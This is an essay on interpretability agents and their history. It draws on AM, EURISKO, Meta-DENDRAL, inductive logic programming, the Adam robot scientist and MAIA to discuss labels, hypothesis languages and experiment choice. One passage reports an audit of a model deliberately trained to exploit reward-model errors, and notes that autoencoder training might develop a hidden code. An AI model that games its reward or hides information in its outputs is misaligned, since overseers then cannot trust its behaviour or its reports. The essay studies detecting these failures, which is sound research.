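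Short code was not enough if the same symbol had two meanings. EURISKO tried to generalise Lisp functions by deleting some conditions joined by AND. This often caused errors because Lisp programmers also use AND to run steps in order, and deleting a step breaks the sequence. EURISKO eventually recorded a rule that distinguished the two uses.

The level of description mattered too. When Lenat applied EURISKO to microchips, he first gave it a language of materials and electric fields, and it quickly produced well-known devices such as the MOSFET transistor. Lenat attributed this to the devices being "short sentences in the language". An expert in chip design judged this level too low, so they switched to a language of paths along which current can flow. With this new language, EURISKO found a compact device that performs two logical operations at once.

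The diagnosis is plausible, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Lenat derived his criteria for a good domain from AM's and EURISKO's results, then used them to explain the same results, an argument he called "admittedly circular". He also helped EURISKO design fleets for a war game by checking its runs about every 12 hours, deleting rules he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. In elementary mathematics, where the new notation should have worked well, EURISKO repeated many of AM's results but found no powerful new rules specific to the subject.

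### Haase's amendment

Haase accepted the diagnosis but thought it incomplete. Multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting point and the divisors of a number were five edits away, so a program that tried every edit would eventually have found both. Haase thought it mattered more that AM defined numbers and primes as concepts of their own, because these concepts let it concentrate its search and recognise later results as interesting.

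Haase therefore added a requirement, which he called closure, that the step that forms new concepts must be able to use its own results as inputs. CANONIZE fails this requirement. One rule that meets it defines a new concept for the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM found that some factorisations are pairs, made a concept of them, and searched for the numbers that have such factorisations, which are the primes. Because the primes were a concept like any other, AM could go on to investigate sums of primes, which it could not have done if it had only recorded how often factorisations are pairs.

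Haase's own program, CYRANO, had a version of CANONIZE that defined the groups explicitly, such as the class of all lists with five elements. In principle, it could look for groups among these groups. In 1987 this was still a prediction, because CYRANO had not progressed far enough to test it. Haase's explanation of why CANONIZE stalled is therefore better supported than his remedy.

### Whether a revision changes the claim

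Interpretability agents usually write their hypotheses in English, where a small edit may or may not produce a new hypothesis about a neural network. Changing "copies the day" to "transfers the day" keeps the same proposed mechanism, while changing it to "computes the next day" proposes a different one. An agent that revises its explanation for several rounds may therefore be testing several hypotheses or rewording the same one.

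English is also ambiguous in ways that EURISKO's notation tried to prevent. Lenat's example was the statement that the size of ships is large. It could mean that every ship is large, that ships are large unless stated otherwise, that there are many ships, or that EURISKO's records about ships take up a lot of memory. He listed six meanings and made whoever entered the fact choose one. "Head 8.3 handles days" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the head attends to the names of days, that it makes those names more likely in the output, or that the model cannot answer questions about days without it.

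The first check is to write down what each version of an explanation predicts for the same intervention. Suppose an agent studying head 8.3 has produced three descriptions, and the researcher runs the "yesterday was" test that the agent in the imaginary run skipped, with the patch from Friday. If the head's output largely determines the answer, the descriptions predict the following:

| Description of head 8.3 | Answer that should become more likely |
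|---|---|
| Copies the name of the day to the last position | Thursday |
| Moves information about which day it is to the end of the prompt | Thursday |
| Works out the next day | Saturday |

The first two descriptions make the same claim on this test, so moving from one to the other is progress only if another experiment distinguishes them. If the agent cannot name such an experiment, the researcher should count them as one hypothesis. Moving to the third description changes the claim, and a single patch can test whether the change is an improvement.

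Some revisions change only claims that aren't about the mechanism. Adding "French" to InterpAgent's label for the informal-French feature improved the prediction of which messages activate it, but left open how the feature affects the model's output once active. Finding that out would take a different revision and a different test.

Haase's closure requirement also suggests that explanations could be written as programs when other agents will build on them. If one agent reports that head 8.3 is a "successor head", an agent explaining the whole circuit has to guess what the phrase implies, much as Lenat had to supply the meaning of TTT. The first agent could instead write a short program that takes a prompt and returns the expected attention pattern and change in the output. The second agent could run that program, combine it with programs for other heads, and compare the combined prediction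 with the target model's behavior. If the prediction failed, the second agent could look for the head whose program was wrong.

### Who supplied the meaning of a label

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for a habit he called "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains the term as giving parts of a program intuitive names, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest. Readers then credit the program with the human ability they associate with the name.

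The second check is to replace the name with a neutral code and see what the evidence still shows. AM's run is a good test case because the record notes many of the names the user supplied.

The first concept, "Numbers", is called C1 here. Joining three members of C1 gave the same result however AM grouped them. Repeated joining turned out to be the same operation as a kind of multiplication that AM had reached another way. Both facts are true of whole numbers, so the name fits well. It is slightly too broad, though, because C1 has no negative numbers, and taking a larger member from a smaller one gives zero.

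The user also named one of AM's findings "the unique factorization theorem". If a neutral code replaces that name, the finding is still that for every number AM tested, exactly one bag of primes multiplied to give that number. This is what the theorem states, although AM only checked examples and could not prove it.

"Goldbach's conjecture" does less well. The conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *Results*, AM listed the bags of numbers that add up to each even number and found that at least one bag always consisted of primes. At that step the record does not limit the bags to two numbers, though a note on a later step does mention two primes. Without the limit, the finding is trivial, because anyone can reach any even number by adding enough 2s. If AM's bags could be any size, the difficult part of the conjecture came from the name. (Other researchers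 later disputed parts of Lenat's reporting on AM more generally.)

The same check works on components of a language model. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, known as a name mover, can be called K instead. On prompts like the Mary and John sentence, K raises the probability that the next token is the name it attends to, which is good evidence for the label "mover".

The evidence for "name" is weaker because every one of these prompts calls for a name, so a head that copies any word it attends to would behave the same way. A researcher could test for this by writing prompts in which the model has to repeat a city or a tool and checking whether K copies those too. They could also run K on ordinary text to measure how much of its activity involves names.

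A label such as "deception feature" needs more caution, because the conclusions readers draw from it matter more. Suppose an agent gives this label to a feature that is active on passages about liars, fraud and disguises. The evidence shows that the feature responds to text about deception. It does not show that the feature is active when the model itself gives an answer that contradicts its own information, which is what many readers will take the label to mean.

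Two prompts could help distinguish these readings. The first states that a door code is 4417 and that a guard often gives visitors a wrong code, then asks the model for the code. The second states the same code and instructs the model to give the visitor a wrong one. Both mention wrong codes, but only the second calls for a false answer. If F is equally active during both answers, it probably tracks the subject of the text. If F is more active during the second, the researcher can weaken it and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer 4417. Even then, F might represent the instruction and have no role when a model misleads someone without being told to, so the researcher would need examples of that too.

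### The case for suggestive names

Few researchers would want to work entirely with codes. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, observed that names matter a great deal to people, who can draw on the metaphors and imagery a name brings to mind. AM and EURISKO contained large blocks of code for choosing names, but they mostly merged old names and often asked a person for a better one. One of AM's names for multiplication was "Coa-repeat2-Add2", which suggests very little to a reader. Someone who reads "multiplication" can immediately think of things to test, such as whether the order of the inputs matters or whether multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged.

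Haase defended loose terms against McDermott's criticism. He wrote that researchers who built discovery programs did not believe a program's "concepts" were concepts in the full sense. They used the word to describe the problem they were working on, and kept returning to that description when they analysed what a program had done. This is a fair defence of the people who build a system, since they know what each word stands for, but it is less help to someone who reads only the finished explanation.

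A suggestive name is most useful when someone treats it as a prediction, as Lenat did in 1976 with one of his own. He had attached some of AM's rules to a concept called "Operation", which implied that they would work for any operation. He cited McDermott's point that such a label might merely give a person reading the code that impression. To test whether the rules were that general, he added points, lines, angles, triangles and tests of their equality to AM, with no new rules.

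AM found examples of all the new concepts and derived congruent and similar triangles, among other things. Lenat concluded that the rules were general, though he added in a footnote that this might be "a very good illusion". It was a single experiment, and plane geometry is still mathematics, so it could not show that the rules would work everywhere. But it did test the label "general", because the rules could have failed in geometry.

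Researchers can do the same with an agent's labels by splitting the work between two people or models. The first reads "name mover" or "deception feature" and lists what should happen if the label is right. The second sees only K or F and the results of experiments that test those predictions, and writes a description from scratch. If that description includes the part of the label that matters, the evidence supports the label. If the description of F mentions only stories about liars, the agent should change its label to match.

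## Which hypotheses the system could state

If a researcher asks an agent to replace a misleading label, the agent can choose only from the statements it is able to make. In the imaginary run, the agent gave each head only one role, so more experiments would not have led it to report a second role for head 8.3.

### Language bias

A system's hypothesis language, *H*, is the set of statements it can propose. Given data *D* and a scoring rule *S*, the system returns

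*ĥ* = argmax *S*(*h*, *D*), over all *h* in *H*

The system returns the highest-scoring statement in *H*, the set of hypotheses it can state. It does this whether or not *H* contains the true explanation, and the output looks the same in both cases. Language bias is the restriction that *H* places on possible findings before the system sees any data. For example, BACON.4 had no rule for taking sines, so it could not have stated the sine law of refraction if its builders had given it only the angles.

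A system may also prefer some statements in *H* to others, usually the shorter ones. Data can overcome a preference. Suppose a system deducts one point for each wrong prediction and one for each word in the hypothesis. Hypothesis A has 2 words and is wrong about 10 percent of passages, while hypothesis B has 12 words and is never wrong. After *n* passages, their scores are:

- A: −0.1*n* − 2
- B: −12

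A scores higher until passage 100, and B scores higher from then on. If B is not in *H*, the system returns A no matter how many passages it reads.

In practice a strong preference can have the same effect as a restriction, because agents run few tests. InterpAgent tries each hypothesis on 24 prompts, which is too few for B to win under this scoring rule.

### Meta-DENDRAL and the half-order theory

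The builders of Meta-DENDRAL, a 1970s chemistry program, wrote down most of the limits on what it could find. The program looked for rules that would predict the peaks in a molecule's mass spectrum from its known structure. Each kind of fragment appears in the spectrum as a peak at its mass. The program typically received the spectra of six to ten related molecules, with 50 to 150 peaks in each.

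Bennett, Buchanan and colleagues (1979), in *Applications-oriented AI Research*, give this example of a rule:

N–C–C–C → N–C\*C–C

If a molecule contains a nitrogen atom followed by three carbons, the bond at the asterisk breaks, and the spectrum has a peak at the mass of the piece on the left.

To learn such rules, the program first needed to know which breaks could have caused each peak. The simplest assumption, which its builders called the zero-order theory, was that any set of bonds could break. That allowed far too many explanations, so they added limits and called the result the half-order theory. These were the main ones:

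- Double bonds, triple bonds and the bonds in aromatic rings (such as benzene) do not break.
- Two bonds to the same carbon atom do not break together.
- At most three bonds break in one fragmentation, and at most two fragmentations follow each other.
- Only fragments with more than two carbon atoms appear in the data.
- At most two hydrogen atoms move between fragments after a break.

The program then worked in three steps. The first was INTSUM. For each peak, it listed the permitted breaks that would give a fragment of that mass, then added up the evidence for each kind of break across all the molecules.

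RULEGEN, the second part, searched for more general rules. It started from X\*X, which means that any bond breaks, and made the rule more specific by adding details about the atoms around the bond. It could specify which element an atom was, how many hydrogen and non-hydrogen neighbours it had, and how many of its neighbours had double bonds to it. The effect is easy to see on a molecule that Bennett and colleagues use, CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–NH–CH₂–CH₂–CH₂–CH₃, whose spectrum has peaks at 72 and 86 that the example rule explains. If one bond breaks at a time and no hydrogen atoms move, the rules predict these masses:

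| Rule | Bonds that break | Predicted masses |
|---|---|---|
| X\*X | Any bond, except those to hydrogen | 15, 29, 43, 57, 58, 72, 86, 100 |
| C\*C | Any bond between two carbons | 15, 29, 43, 72, 86, 100 |
| N–C\*C–C | The bond one carbon away from the nitrogen | 72, 86 |

RULEGEN evaluated rules by the peaks they explained and gave little weight to peaks they wrongly predicted. RULEMOD, the last part, dealt with those wrong predictions by merging overlapping rules, removing redundant ones, and making others more specific or more general.

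The half-order theory made this search manageable. The new rules that Meta-DENDRAL found were for ketoandrostanes, a group of steroids whose skeleton has 22 bonds between carbon atoms. Under the zero-order theory, about 4.2 million (2²² − 1) sets of those bonds could break. Allowing at most three bonds to break in a single fragmentation leaves 1,793 sets, and the other limits remove more.

The limits also kept the results meaningful to chemists. Bennett and colleagues compare this with purely statistical programs, which report any association in the data. Such programs can find patterns that an investigator's bias would hide, but the important patterns are easily lost among the trivial ones. Bennett and colleagues also describe a version of Meta-DENDRAL for carbon-13 nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. This version needed no half-order theory, because each peak already came matched to one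 atom.

These limits meant that Meta-DENDRAL could only find rules within a framework that chemists already accepted. For butylamine, CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–CH₂–NH₂, the example rule correctly predicts the tallest peak, at mass 30. But that fragment contains only one carbon atom, so the limit on small fragments would have kept INTSUM from using the peak as evidence for the rule. The builders had made each limit easy to change, but a chemist would have to suspect that this one was the problem before removing it.

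A limit could also lead the program to the wrong explanation. In a spectrum that gives masses only to the nearest whole number, losing carbon monoxide (CO) and losing ethylene (C₂H₄) both appear as a drop of 28. If the limits ruled out the break that releases ethylene, INTSUM could attribute a peak caused by ethylene loss to carbon monoxide and record the peak as explained.

Chemists could also ask to see certain rules first, such as those that mention nitrogen. This changed only the order of the rules, not which ones the system could state.

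Meta-DENDRAL reproduced published rules for two classes of molecules and found new ones for three families of ketoandrostanes. Its builders published the new rules in a chemistry journal in 1976. Valdes-Perez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, lists this as an early machine discovery to appear in a journal of its own field, and recommends such publication as evidence that a result is real and new. He also considers it unfair to criticise programs for relying on choices people had already made, since all scientists build on earlier work. This argument is a good defence of the half-order theory, especially as the theory's limits were written down. But publication can only support the rules a program found, and gives little evidence about the rules it could not state.

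### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming, a field Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, makes the hypothesis language part of the input. The user supplies examples, background facts and a list of predicates that may appear in a rule. The system then searches for rules that fit the examples, often from general to specific, as RULEGEN did.

Suppose a researcher wants a rule for when a neuron fires and has tested four words:

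| Word | Does the neuron fire? | day | capitalised | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | No | No | Yes | No |
| noon | No | No | No | Yes |

Here "day" means that the word names a day of the week, and "time" means that it has something to do with time. If the researcher permits all three predicates, the system can learn this rule:

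fires(X) ← day(X)

The neuron fires on a word if the word names a day. If the researcher removes "day" from the list, the system learns a different rule:

fires(X) ← capitalised(X), time(X)

Now the neuron fires on capitalised words related to time. Both rules fit all four examples, so we cannot tell from the score that a predicate is missing. However, only the second rule covers "March".

Testing "March" also shows how a preference differs from a restriction. With all three predicates, the system chose the first rule because it was shorter, and it can switch to the second if the neuron fires on "March". With "day" removed, the system starts from the second rule. If the neuron does not fire on "March", that rule is wrong, but the system has no better one to switch to because the two remaining predicates do not distinguish "March" from "Tuesday".

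A declared list may not include the right predicate. Some systems can invent new predicates, but they build them from the permitted ones, so they could not recover "day" in this example. Declaring the list still helps, because anyone can read it before looking at the result and ask what is missing.

### English as a hypothesis language

DENDRAL, the program that Meta-DENDRAL supplied with rules, could list every molecular structure that fitted a chemist's constraints. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe an informal study that ran the program on the constraints from about a dozen published papers. It often found structures other than the published one that fitted equally well. Further data showed that the published structure was right in all but one case, where the chemist agreed that a few of the alternatives might be correct.

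Nobody can list every possible explanation in English. Lindsay and colleagues considered generating English sentences and pointed out that there are far too many of fifty words or fewer to list, and that the right answer might be longer. They also noted that the obvious ways of generating sentences follow only grammar, while the evidence is about meaning. Language models have largely solved the problem of meaning, because they propose sentences that make sense given the evidence. They still cannot list every possible explanation, so a researcher cannot know which ones an agent never considered.

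English can express almost any hypothesis, including long and complicated ones, but the language an agent uses is much smaller because its instructions, answer length and training all favour certain kinds of sentence.

First, agents tend to describe components using single human concepts. Suppose a neuron's activation rises steadily with the number of characters since the last line break. An agent that sees only the strongest examples might write "fires on long lines". That is roughly right, but it replaces a running count with a category. The agent could describe the count in English, but it would have to propose a quantity when most of the labels it has read name a topic.

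Agents also tend to describe the input that activates a component, even when its effect on the output is simpler to describe. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" has one effect, but it seems to do two unrelated things when described by its inputs.

The third tendency is to give each component one role. Imagine a neuron that fires on 100 passages in a large collection. Sixty of them give the times of tides, and forty contain legal citations. An agent could describe it in any of these ways:

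| Description | Firing passages covered | Other passages wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the times of tides | 60 | 0 |
| Fires on numbers in formal documents | 100 | 900 |
| Fires on the times of tides and on legal citations | 100 | 0 |

The third description is correct and still only one sentence long. But an agent that must end with one unified hypothesis, as Haklay and colleagues' agent must, would have good reason to choose the first. If tides activate the neuron more strongly than citations do, the top 20 passages may all be about tides, and the agent may never see a citation.

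The omission matters when someone acts on the description. A developer who switches off the "tide neuron" to test whether the model can still read tide tables may also change how it handles court cases, and would have no reason to check for that.

Still, there is a good argument for short descriptions, because an agent allowed unlimited clauses can write one for each passage and explain nothing. A reasonable compromise is to allow several clauses but test each on new passages. "Legal citations" would pass this test, while a clause that only repeats the wording of one passage would probably fail.

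### Tools that translate activations into English

In the methods described so far, a language model guesses a component's function from its behaviour. Two newer kinds of tool use a language model trained to read the activations directly.

An activation oracle answers questions about a target model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes it as a fine-tuned version of the target model that receives activations in its prompt along with a question, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on examples where they already know the answer.

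A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model as a pair:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, under 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation.
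3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The team's autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

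This measure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The team began by training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. In the finished autoencoders, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not relying on a hidden code.

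The descriptions still contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these rarer. General themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct topic but named a source that the passage never mentioned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces the problem to the score, which compares one vector with another and so does not test whether the description's statements are true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by extending the method in several ways, but found that long training could make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

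The main argument for these tools is that they are not limited to a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A natural-language autoencoder trained on general text did mention that idea, and agents that used it could identify the cause of the behaviour. (Tools of this kind have not helped in every audit.)

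This comparison somewhat favours the natural-language autoencoder, because its two halves started as copies of the model under study, which had already learned about these errors from its training documents. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the idea that connected them.

The researcher's question limits what an oracle can report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched languages, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Few people would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the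 user as Russian.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. The team's oracles gave confident false answers, and rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10 percentage points. Oracles are still convenient when a researcher already has a specific question to ask about thousands of passages. It helps to include some passages where the answer is known to be no.

Both tools describe the information present at one point in a text, but they don't explain what a component does with it. At the last word of "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is", a description might include Tuesday and a prediction that the name of the next day will follow. That description would be accurate whether head 8.3 copied the day or worked out the next one.

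An intervention can at least show whether the model uses the information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the team replaced the rabbit, habit and carrots in the description with a mouse, house and cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it gives much better evidence than the description alone.

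### Code and causal models

Explanations written as code are easier for agents to build on, and code also suits components with several roles. A program for the tide neuron might return "fires" if a passage contains the time of a tide or matches the format of a legal citation, and "does not fire" otherwise. The program can have as many branches and exceptions as needed, and anyone can run it on a million passages without a language model to interpret it.

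Code has its own language bias. A program can easily recognise citations by their format, but informal French about a technical problem has no such format. An agent that must write short programs may therefore describe the French feature as a list of common words. Letting the program call a language model to judge whether a passage is informal allows the agent to express more, but brings back some of the ambiguity of English.

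A causal model is more useful when the question is how several parts work together. It consists of a few variables, the way each depends on the others, and a claim about where the network stores each one. For questions about tomorrow and yesterday, it could be as simple as this:

answer = day + shift (counting round the week)

Here "day" is the day in the prompt, and "shift" is +1 for tomorrow and −1 for yesterday. To test the claim that head 8.3 carries "day" and another head carries "shift", a researcher can replace each head's output separately and compare the results with the equation. With the prompt "If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is", patching "Friday" into head 8.3 should give "Saturday", patching "yesterday" into the other head should give "Monday", and doing both should give "Thursday". An English description such as "head 8.3 handles days" does not imply these three answers.

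The equation still assumes that the network represents the two variables separately. The network might instead have memorised all 14 combinations of day and direction, in which case no single part would represent "day" on its own. The patches would then give the wrong answers, but they would not reveal the right model. Someone would have to propose a memorised table and test it separately.

English is best for a first guess because it can describe almost any kind of pattern. Once a guess looks promising, an agent can translate it into code to describe when a component fires, or into a causal model to explain how the network produces an answer. If part of the guess is hard to translate, that part may be too vague to test, or the new language may be too narrow to express it. A researcher can find out which by writing down what that part predicts.

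### Testing for an answer outside the language

The simplest safeguard is to let the agent answer "none of these". An agent that must choose the best of four descriptions will always choose one, even if all four are poor.

The option to answer "none of these" is useful only if the agent takes it when it should. A researcher can test this on 40 components whose roles are well established, giving the agent four descriptions that include the right one for 20 of them and four that all belong to other components for the rest. An agent that answers "none of these" for 1 of the first group and 18 of the second can recognise when the right description is missing. If it gives that answer for only 2 of the second group, its choices on new components are weak evidence that the chosen descriptions are right, since it would probably have chosen one even if all four were wrong.

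Meta-DENDRAL's builders developed a stricter version of this idea. Bennett and colleagues describe a method called version spaces, which keeps every form of a rule's left-hand side that is consistent with the examples so far. Each new example can eliminate some of these forms. If none are left, either one of the examples is wrong or the correct rule is not in the language. When no rule covers an example, many inductive logic programs store it as a separate fact. A long list of such facts similarly suggests that a predicate is missing.

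English descriptions have no such built-in warning, so researchers have to measure what the description leaves out. For the tide neuron, they would collect all the passages on which it fires and remove those about tides. Forty would remain, and a second agent could examine them without seeing the first description. If it writes "legal citations" and that description holds on new passages, the first description was incomplete. If it finds nothing, researchers can reword the remaining passages slightly. If the neuron still fires on most of them, it is probably responding to something systematic that neither agent has described.

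The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of the variance in activations a natural-language autoencoder reconstructs. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstruction misses 30 percent of the variance. FVE does not measure how much the missing part matters, because a small part of an activation can determine the model's answer.

To find out, a researcher can replace the original activation in the target model with the reconstruction. Suppose the model gives "Wednesday" a probability of 0.70 with the original and 0.68 with the reconstruction. The missing part has little effect on this answer, so the researcher can concentrate on checking whether the statements in the description are true. If the probability falls to 0.20, the description has probably left out something the answer depends on, although the reconstructor may have decoded a good description poorly. Generating several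 more descriptions of the same activation with the verbaliser can help separate these possibilities. If the reconstruction from one of them brings the probability back up, the researcher can start by examining the details that only that description contains.

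## How the system chose its experiments

An agent can state the right explanation and still never test it against the wrong ones. In the imaginary run, all three hypotheses about head 8.3 predicted the results of both patches, so the agent never learned which was true.

### Tests that a hypothesis can fail

A result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis could have failed the test. To find such a test, a researcher can extend the earlier table of predictions for head 8.3 and look for a row where the rivals differ:

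| Experiment | Copies the day or month | Works out the next one | Copies the last capitalised word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from Friday into a "tomorrow is" prompt | Saturday | Saturday | Saturday |
| Patch from May into a "next month is" prompt | June | June | June |
| Patch from Friday into a "yesterday was" prompt | Thursday | Saturday | Thursday |
| Read the head's attention on "If today is Tuesday, Anna, tomorrow is" | Tuesday | Tuesday | Anna |

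If several rows separate the rivals, the researcher can calculate which is likely to teach the most. When an experiment has two possible outcomes and each hypothesis firmly predicts one of them, the expected information in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict the first outcome. Suppose the researcher gives "copies the day" and "works out the next day" a probability of 40 percent each, and "copies the last capitalised word" 20 percent. Then the "tomorrow" and "next month" patches are worth 0 bits, the "yesterday" patch 0.97 and the prompt with Anna 0.72. The researcher should start with "yesterday". If the answer moves towards Saturday, only one hypothesis is left. If it moves towards Thursday, the prompt with Anna can separate the other two.

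People often neglect to test cases that don't fit their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had tested 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

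A test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. If the guess is "even numbers in increasing order" and the rule is "going up by two", then 2, 8, 20 fits the guess and gets a "no". Looking for a test on which rival guesses disagree is therefore safer than simply trying to refute the favoured one.

### A robot that chose experiments by cost

The robot scientist project at Aberystwyth University in Wales turned this reasoning into a procedure. Its first system, from 2004, had to rediscover which yeast genes make which enzymes in a well-understood pathway that produces three amino acids. In each experiment, it took yeast with one gene deleted, added one or two chemicals, and checked whether the yeast grew. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of yeast without the gene YPR060C. This yeast does not grow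 on chorismate but does grow on prephenate, so it has probably lost the ability to turn chorismate into prephenate.

Eight strains and nine chemicals gave 360 possible experiments. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, running them all would have taken more than 180 days, and the most expensive chemical cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest. The system therefore estimated, for each experiment, the total cost of reaching an answer if it ran that experiment next:

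expected cost ≈ *C* + *c* × [*p* *J*₁ + (1 − *p*) *J*₂]

Here *C* is the cost of the experiment, *c* is the average cost of the remaining ones, and *p* is the probability that the yeast grows. *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the estimated numbers of further experiments the system will need after growth and after no growth. Identifying a hypothesis of probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* yes-or-no results, rounded up, and each *J* is the average of this number over the hypotheses that remain.

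Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the remaining experiments cost 60 on average. An experiment with indole costs 190 and splits the hypotheses into two pairs, so one more experiment will identify the right one, for a total of 250. An experiment with anthranilate costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. A quarter of the time this identifies the right hypothesis, and otherwise about two more experiments are needed, for an average total of 100. The system would choose anthranilate, even though that experiment gives less information on average. Most prompts cost about the same, so an interpretability agent has little reason to choose a less informative test.

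*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists tried the same task in early trials, and the best needed about as many rounds as the robot.

For five of the eight genes, the system finished with two to four possible answers because the laboratory did not have the chemicals needed to tell the answers apart. It reported all of them instead of picking one.

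### Adam's new hypotheses

Adam, the fully automated successor, repeated the 2004 task and then looked for knowledge that nobody had. For this it used a simpler way of choosing experiments, without the cost formula. The project's *Supporting Online Material* describes the steps:

1. Adam searched a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, for reactions whose enzyme had no known gene.
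2. It looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched yeast for genes with similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis.
3. It chose chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme, provided the laboratory had them.
4. It predicted that each chemical would affect yeast without the gene differently from ordinary yeast.
5. Robots grew both kinds of yeast with and without the chemical, 24 times each, and tracked growth by measuring how cloudy each sample became.
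6. Statistical programs tested whether the two kinds of yeast had responded differently.

Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days. Because the experiments included a comparison with ordinary yeast, a chemical that helps all yeast grow would not have counted as support for a hypothesis.

In 2009 Adam's builders reported on 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The results break down as follows:

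| Result | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, with significant evidence (P < 0.05) | 12 |
| Already supported by earlier research that Adam's database lacked or left incomplete | 6 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |
| New, without significant evidence | 1 |

The builders then checked by hand three genes that might code for the same enzyme in the pathway that makes lysine. They purified the protein from each gene and measured whether it carried out the reaction. All three did, though the builders still described one gene as only "probably" coding for the enzyme. Another already had support in the literature, so these direct checks covered two of the 12 new findings. In its press release, the University of Cambridge (2009) stated more broadly that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as "both novel and correct".

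The probable mistake concerned a gene called BCY1, which Adam hypothesized makes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Adam tested 11 chemicals that should affect the yeast if this were true, and all 11 had the predicted effect. But earlier research had shown that BCY1 makes part of a protein that controls other enzymes, and losing that control could also explain the growth. Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so it could not represent this alternative or look for a test to distinguish the two explanations. In 2010 Sparkes and colleagues called Adam's conclusion incorrect but noted some evidence that the gene might do both jobs.

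Adam's statistics did not reveal the problem with BCY1. Its result had a P-value below 0.0001, among the strongest of the 20. One of the genes that passed the manual check had a P-value of 0.03, and a hypothesis that the literature supports had one of 0.14. A low P-value meant that deleting the gene changed how the yeast responded, but it could not show that the missing enzyme was the reason. Testing ten more chemicals chosen in the same way would not have shown it either. Purifying the BCY1 protein and testing it on glutamine would have been much more informative.

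### MAIA's image experiments

Interpretability agents choose experiments with a language model instead of a formula. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, which studied neurons in vision models. MAIA ran on GPT-4V and wrote short Python programs that called tools to retrieve the 15 images that activated a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit images, and log results.

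Image editing made it easy to test competing hypotheses. If a neuron responds to photographs of antelopes, it might respond to the horns or to the whole animal. MAIA could add antelope horns to a picture of a horse and check whether the neuron fired. It could also ask a new instance of GPT-4V, with no access to the earlier experiments, to describe what a group of images had in common. The team added this tool to limit confirmation bias, since a model that has already proposed "horns" may wrongly report horns in other images.

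The team evaluated the descriptions on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones, and the team measured the neuron's response to the resulting images. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than those of an earlier one-shot method on all three models, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts, who described a quarter of the neurons.

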